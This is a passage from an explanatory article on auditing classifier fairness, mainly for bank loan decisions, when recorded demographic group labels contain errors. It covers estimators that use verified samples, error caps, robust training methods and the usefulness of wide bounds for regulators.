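If the auditor chooses the verified people at random from the audit file, the auditor does not need even the two relationships. The auditor can take the recorded gap in the whole file and add the difference between the true and recorded gaps in the verified sample. Suppose a file has 10,000 people in two equal groups, the bank approves about half of each, 5% of the group records are wrong, and the auditor verifies 400 people. Using only those 400 people would give a margin of about ±0.10. The combined estimate has a margin of about ±0.05, because only the wrong records add noise to the correction.

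*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) applies a related idea to missing outcome labels, using simulated samples of 100 or 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled records. Its estimates stayed unbiased even when the classifier's predictions were pure noise. The groups are known, so the results support the design but do not show whether it works when group records are wrong.

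Random selection is hard to achieve when people can refuse to answer. Elzayn and colleagues mention voluntary surveys and matching to administrative data as sources of verified group labels, but people who answer or match may differ from the rest. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines both random and non-random gaps in group data by hiding labels from complete records. The audits it studies recommend one of several ways to make a model fairer, and hiding labels can change the recommendation. Ordinary audit noise can also change it, so the paper argues that such a change is hard to interpret without a baseline. An auditor with some complete records can measure that baseline by repeating the audit on them with every label present.

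A verified sample can also set the cap γ. Suppose the bank checks 300 records at random and finds three wrong. The estimated error rate is 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 2.6%, or 26 of the bank's 1,000 records. In the worst case, all 26 are among repayers. Thirteen exchanges would then raise the equal opportunity gap from 0.04 to 0.12, and 26 one-way errors could raise it to 0.17. For the finite-κ program with a radius of 15 dollars, the same limit implies κ_A = 15 / 0.026, or about 580 dollars. The check is better used to set the cap, because it provides evidence for the error rate but not for κ_A.

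A cap does not account for whether the bank approved the people whose records were wrong. If the auditor knows what the bank decided for those people, the combined estimate makes better use of the same 300 checks. The cap is more useful when the error rate comes from a separate study that has no data on decisions.

### Adding an allowance for errors to a bound on income changes

An auditor may want to add an allowance for wrong records to the worst-case gap under full trust. For the file of 20, the worst-case gap is 0.20 and the total variation bound allows an error of 0.20. The sum is 0.40, which matches the result from the cap.

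The sum is valid because the total variation allowance counts misplaced people, and a change in incomes does not alter who is misplaced. An allowance based on current decisions may fail. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, the file lists ten members of each in the other group, and the bank approves 60% of each group and 60% of the misplaced members of each. The true and recorded gaps are then both zero, so an allowance based on these decisions would also be zero.

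Suppose the only people near the threshold are the six approved members of group 1 whom the file lists in group 0. A small wage cut makes the bank refuse all six. This lowers group 1's true approval rate, so group 0's true advantage rises to 0.06. The recorded bound on that advantage stays at zero because the file counts the six refusals in group 0.

The error rates must also still apply to the new population. A bank may record groups wrongly more or less often if its application form or its mix of applicants changes. For equal opportunity, the allowance also relies on the labels that identify repayers. If the allowance and the bound on income changes each hold only with some probability, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their chances of failing. Two statements that each hold with 97.5% confidence therefore hold together with at least 95% confidence.

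### Methods that train a new classifier

Much of the work on noisy groups aims to build a fairer model, not to measure how fair an existing one is for an auditor. Wang, Guo and colleagues developed two such methods. The first requires the model to be fair under every distribution within a chosen total variation distance of each listed group's distribution. The second adapts the intervals of Kallus and colleagues. It gives each person a probability of belonging to each true group and requires fairness for every set of probabilities that fits the known error rates.

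Wang, Guo and colleagues tested both methods on the Adult dataset, with three racial groups and equal opportunity, and on 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, with three education groups and equalised odds. They reassigned between 10% and 50% of people to a random other group, trained on the altered groups and measured fairness with the true ones. Unadjusted training violated the fairness limits more as the share of reassigned people increased. Both methods met the limits on average at every share tested but made more prediction errors. The total variation method generally made the most, and Wang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it can be too conservative.

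Their rule sets that distance to the share of a group's true members whom the file lists in another group. This can also make the distance too small when the listed group is larger than the true one. In the Adult dataset, the groups make up about 85%, 10% and 5% of the data, according to *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026). If the file lists 10% of people in a wrong group chosen at random, about half of those listed in the smallest group don't belong to it, so a distance of 0.1 may be too small to include the true group.

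Newer training methods use similar tests. The 2026 work on multi-group classification changes the recorded group for 20% of its training sample. With sex as the attribute, its method was no fairer than an older one, and chance could explain the difference between them. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) studies how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones in each group. With half of the group records in Adult changed, its method had a fairness violation of 0.032, against 0.077 for a model trained without a fairness constraint.

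All these experiments change records at random, and random errors are easier to handle than errors related to decisions. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that a model trained to be fair on inferred groups can still be unfair on the true ones, even if the developer always chooses each person's most likely group. Such a model needs its own audit with verified groups.

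### Are the bounds too wide to use?

A regulator might reasonably object that an interval from −0.18 to 0.37 is useless because it does not show which group fares better. The ends of the interval also require errors in the recorded group to follow extreme patterns that are rare in practice, such as every refused person listed in the minority being a true member.

Kallus and colleagues reply that the width reflects the limits of the data. Any single figure from the same two datasets depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with them. They also show that a milder assumption can narrow the interval. In the mortgage study, they assumed that the relationship between race and loan decisions changes gradually with income. The interval based on income alone then became narrow enough to show that White applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate,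 though the size of any advantage remained unclear.

The reply gives a convincing reason not to report a false point estimate, but it does not settle what a regulator should do with a wide interval. That depends on who has the burden of proof. If the bank must show that its gap is below 0.10, it has failed, because the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.37. If the regulator must show that the gap exceeds 0.10, it cannot do so with the same interval, and the bank has little reason to improve its records.

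Better data can often resolve the question. Xin and colleagues suggest audits by trusted third parties and privacy-preserving links between datasets. They treat tests based on inferred race as diagnostic tools, not definitive measures of discrimination. Linking true group to decision for even a few hundred randomly chosen applicants would provide information that larger unlinked datasets cannot.
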